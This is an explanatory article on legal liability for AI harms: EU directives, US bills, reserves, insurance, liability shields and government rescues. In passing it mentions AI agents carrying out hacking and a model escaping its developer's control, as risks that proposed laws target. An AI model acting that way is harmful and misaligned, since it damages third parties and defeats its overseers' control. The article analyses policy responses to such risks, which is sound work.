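The European Union has moved closer to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim of a defective product does not have to show that its maker was careless. If the technology makes it too difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court can presume either once the victim shows that it is likely. A company cannot reduce what it owes because a third party's act contributed to the damage.

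These rules should raise the chance of payment, but only for some victims. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. After a cyberattack on a hospital, injured patients might have a claim, but the hospital would not. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defense. The defense could matter a great deal for new and unexpected dangers in AI models.

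The directive does not require developers to hold reserves or buy insurance. If the company responsible is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through special funds, preferably without using public money. A country could use this provision to make developers pay into a shared fund in advance.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help victims who must prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend on each country's law.

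In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry liability insurance. It proposed to cap compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries from one incident and €1 million for damaged property. Those limits might suit an accident with a single robot, but a developer in the running example would not test at all with so little at stake.

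### The law in the United States

Congress has not decided who is responsible for an AI disaster, so general state law on negligence and defective products applies. The Trump administration prefers this arrangement, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether existing laws are strong enough, even for the federal government's own cases.

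Several proposals in Congress would make developers more likely to pay:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would allow both negligence and strict liability claims, as Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*, explains.
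- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable for hacking by AI agents if they knew of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

The Hawley and Murphy bill could discourage testing because it bases liability partly on what a developer knew. But it also covers developers that had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities, so skipping tests would not be a sure defense.

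Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. The next Congress may revive them, but Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto them.

The states have mostly required developers to disclose their safety plans. Laws in California, New York and Illinois center on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Developers' duties under New York's law begin on January 1, 2027, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. The text published by the New York State Senate defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and involves the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it would be a natural choice to oversee a reserve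 requirement if the state adopted one.

A published safety plan can also help victims in court. If a developer promised certain tests and skipped them, a plaintiff could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. But a developer that foresees this may promise less.

### Mandatory backing or direct control

Some critics want financial backing as one part of a licensing system. An essay in Common Dreams argues that Congress should bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public without a federal license. The license would require independent evaluation before release, a power to halt training, and insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". Executives would be personally liable for certifying an unsafe model without due care, and neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf.

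Personal liability of that kind would address the problem of founders who sell their shares but keep control. The insurance requirement would be harder to meet. If plausible harm is taken to be $100 billion, no developer could buy enough cover today. Anthropic might satisfy the rule with its own money, but a start-up would have to close or join an industry fund.

People who sell AI insurance also favor more of it. They have a financial interest in this, but they also have evidence that companies want cover that insurers will not yet sell. A mandate could create the steady demand that insurers need before they invest in assessing AI risks, but it could also lead them to sell policies full of exclusions.

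Other proposals would control testing directly. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed letting the secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models.

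Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would require the largest developers to test for serious risks and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths and serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

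Direct control has two large advantages over a reserve. It works before anyone is hurt, and it does not depend on victims winning in court. Its weakness is that regulators must judge the quality of tests, which METR's researchers found difficult even with unusual access. A regulator might recognize an untested model but would struggle to tell a 5% chance of an accident from a 0.5% chance, a difference worth $450 million in the running example. Supporters of licensing need not give up liability, which could still encourage the developer to reduce that risk.

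### Limiting liability

Hyperdimensional argues for limiting liability because unpredictable lawsuits could slow software development, which has driven much of recent US growth. It suggests that, in return for protection from lawsuits, AI companies could divide ordinary risks with their business customers through contracts negotiated by AI systems. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital.

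That idea suits losses between a seller and a buyer. A reader replied that it does not settle what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who has no contract with anyone. Hyperdimensional would let contracts provide for third parties, but it accepts that they would not deal with catastrophes. It also argues that liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore extreme losses. If that is right, a larger reserve would also do less to prevent them than its supporters hope.

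A bill in Illinois would limit liability for the worst harms. As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI has supported a state bill of this kind, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

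Suppose such a law reduced the chance of payment from 20% to 2%. In the running example, a very rich developer would then cut its spending on testing from $30 million to $7 million, and a $1 billion reserve would have no effect on testing. The published protocol would have to make up for the lost testing, and its ability to do so would depend on whether anyone can judge its quality. Haykel's argument for this trade, the best one, is that a developer with immunity can be open about its failures because plaintiffs cannot use them against it. That benefit would be greater if the law required outside auditors to approve the protocol.

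Haykel also describes funds that would compensate victims regardless of fault. A fund would avoid disputes about causation and carelessness, so victims could collect much sooner. Like insurance, it would encourage testing only if better testing lowered what a developer paid.

### Government rescue

A developer may expect the government to pay part of its bill. Anthropic's failure, for example, would hurt many other companies. Its suppliers expect hundreds of billions of dollars from it, and Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If its shares join the main stock indexes, ordinary pension savers will own part of it too. A government might also want to prevent a leading developer from coming under foreign ownership.

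Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government would pay a developer's damages and leave its owners unharmed. A $5 billion reserve then gives the developer the same incentive as a $2.5 billion reserve with no chance of a bailout, and the developer takes the $50 million gamble. Deterring the developer would take a $10 billion reserve.

The government could compensate victims without weakening incentives in this way by requiring the developer to use up its reserve and its shareholders to lose their entire investment before it spends any public money. Legislators would do best to set those terms in advance, because officials during a crisis may prefer to save the company quickly.

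Investors do not seem certain of a government rescue. Zvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt yields about 8.5%. Lenders would probably accept a lower yield if they were sure that taxpayers would cover the debt. But bond prices mostly reflect ordinary business risks, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after an AI disaster.

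In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes that the government openly promise its support through a federal backstop, which would develop in stages and resemble the nuclear industry's arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act. His main aim is to help companies adopt AI by making insurance easier to get. The government can charge for a promised backstop and attach conditions to it, which is an advantage over an improvised rescue. But to encourage safety testing, the charge would have to depend on each developer's testing, like the fee in Trout's scheme.

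### Harm beyond any payment

A catastrophe could cause far more harm than courts would make a developer pay for. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, estimates that one might cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Losses to the wider economy could reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI.

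Anthropic might be able to pay the $100 billion. But US courts generally do not award strangers damages for purely financial losses, such as a factory's lost orders when a supplier shuts down. If those losses came to another $2 trillion, a developer that paid every valid claim would cover less than 5% of the total harm. A reserve cannot correct this, because the developer would not be legally liable for most of the harm.

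Direct damage could also exceed everything a developer owns. Anthropic's assets, estimated at $237 billion, would cover less than a quarter of a $1 trillion disaster. Liability would therefore give it no more reason to prevent a disaster of that size than one that cost $237 billion.

In the most extreme cases, nobody would be left to pay or collect. Zvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors therefore have no financial reason to pay less for shares in a company that creates more of this risk, so the market gives the company no incentive to reduce it.

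Developers' own warnings suggest that ignorance of the risks is not the main problem. Common Dreams notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In September 2026, he and the heads of several rival companies called for slower development. The prospect of also losing $5 billion of company money is unlikely to stop someone who already fears losing everything but continues because competitors would otherwise take the lead.

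A government can act against such a risk only before the harm occurs. It could refuse a license, order every developer to pause, or charge a fee for each dangerous training run, as Trout proposes.
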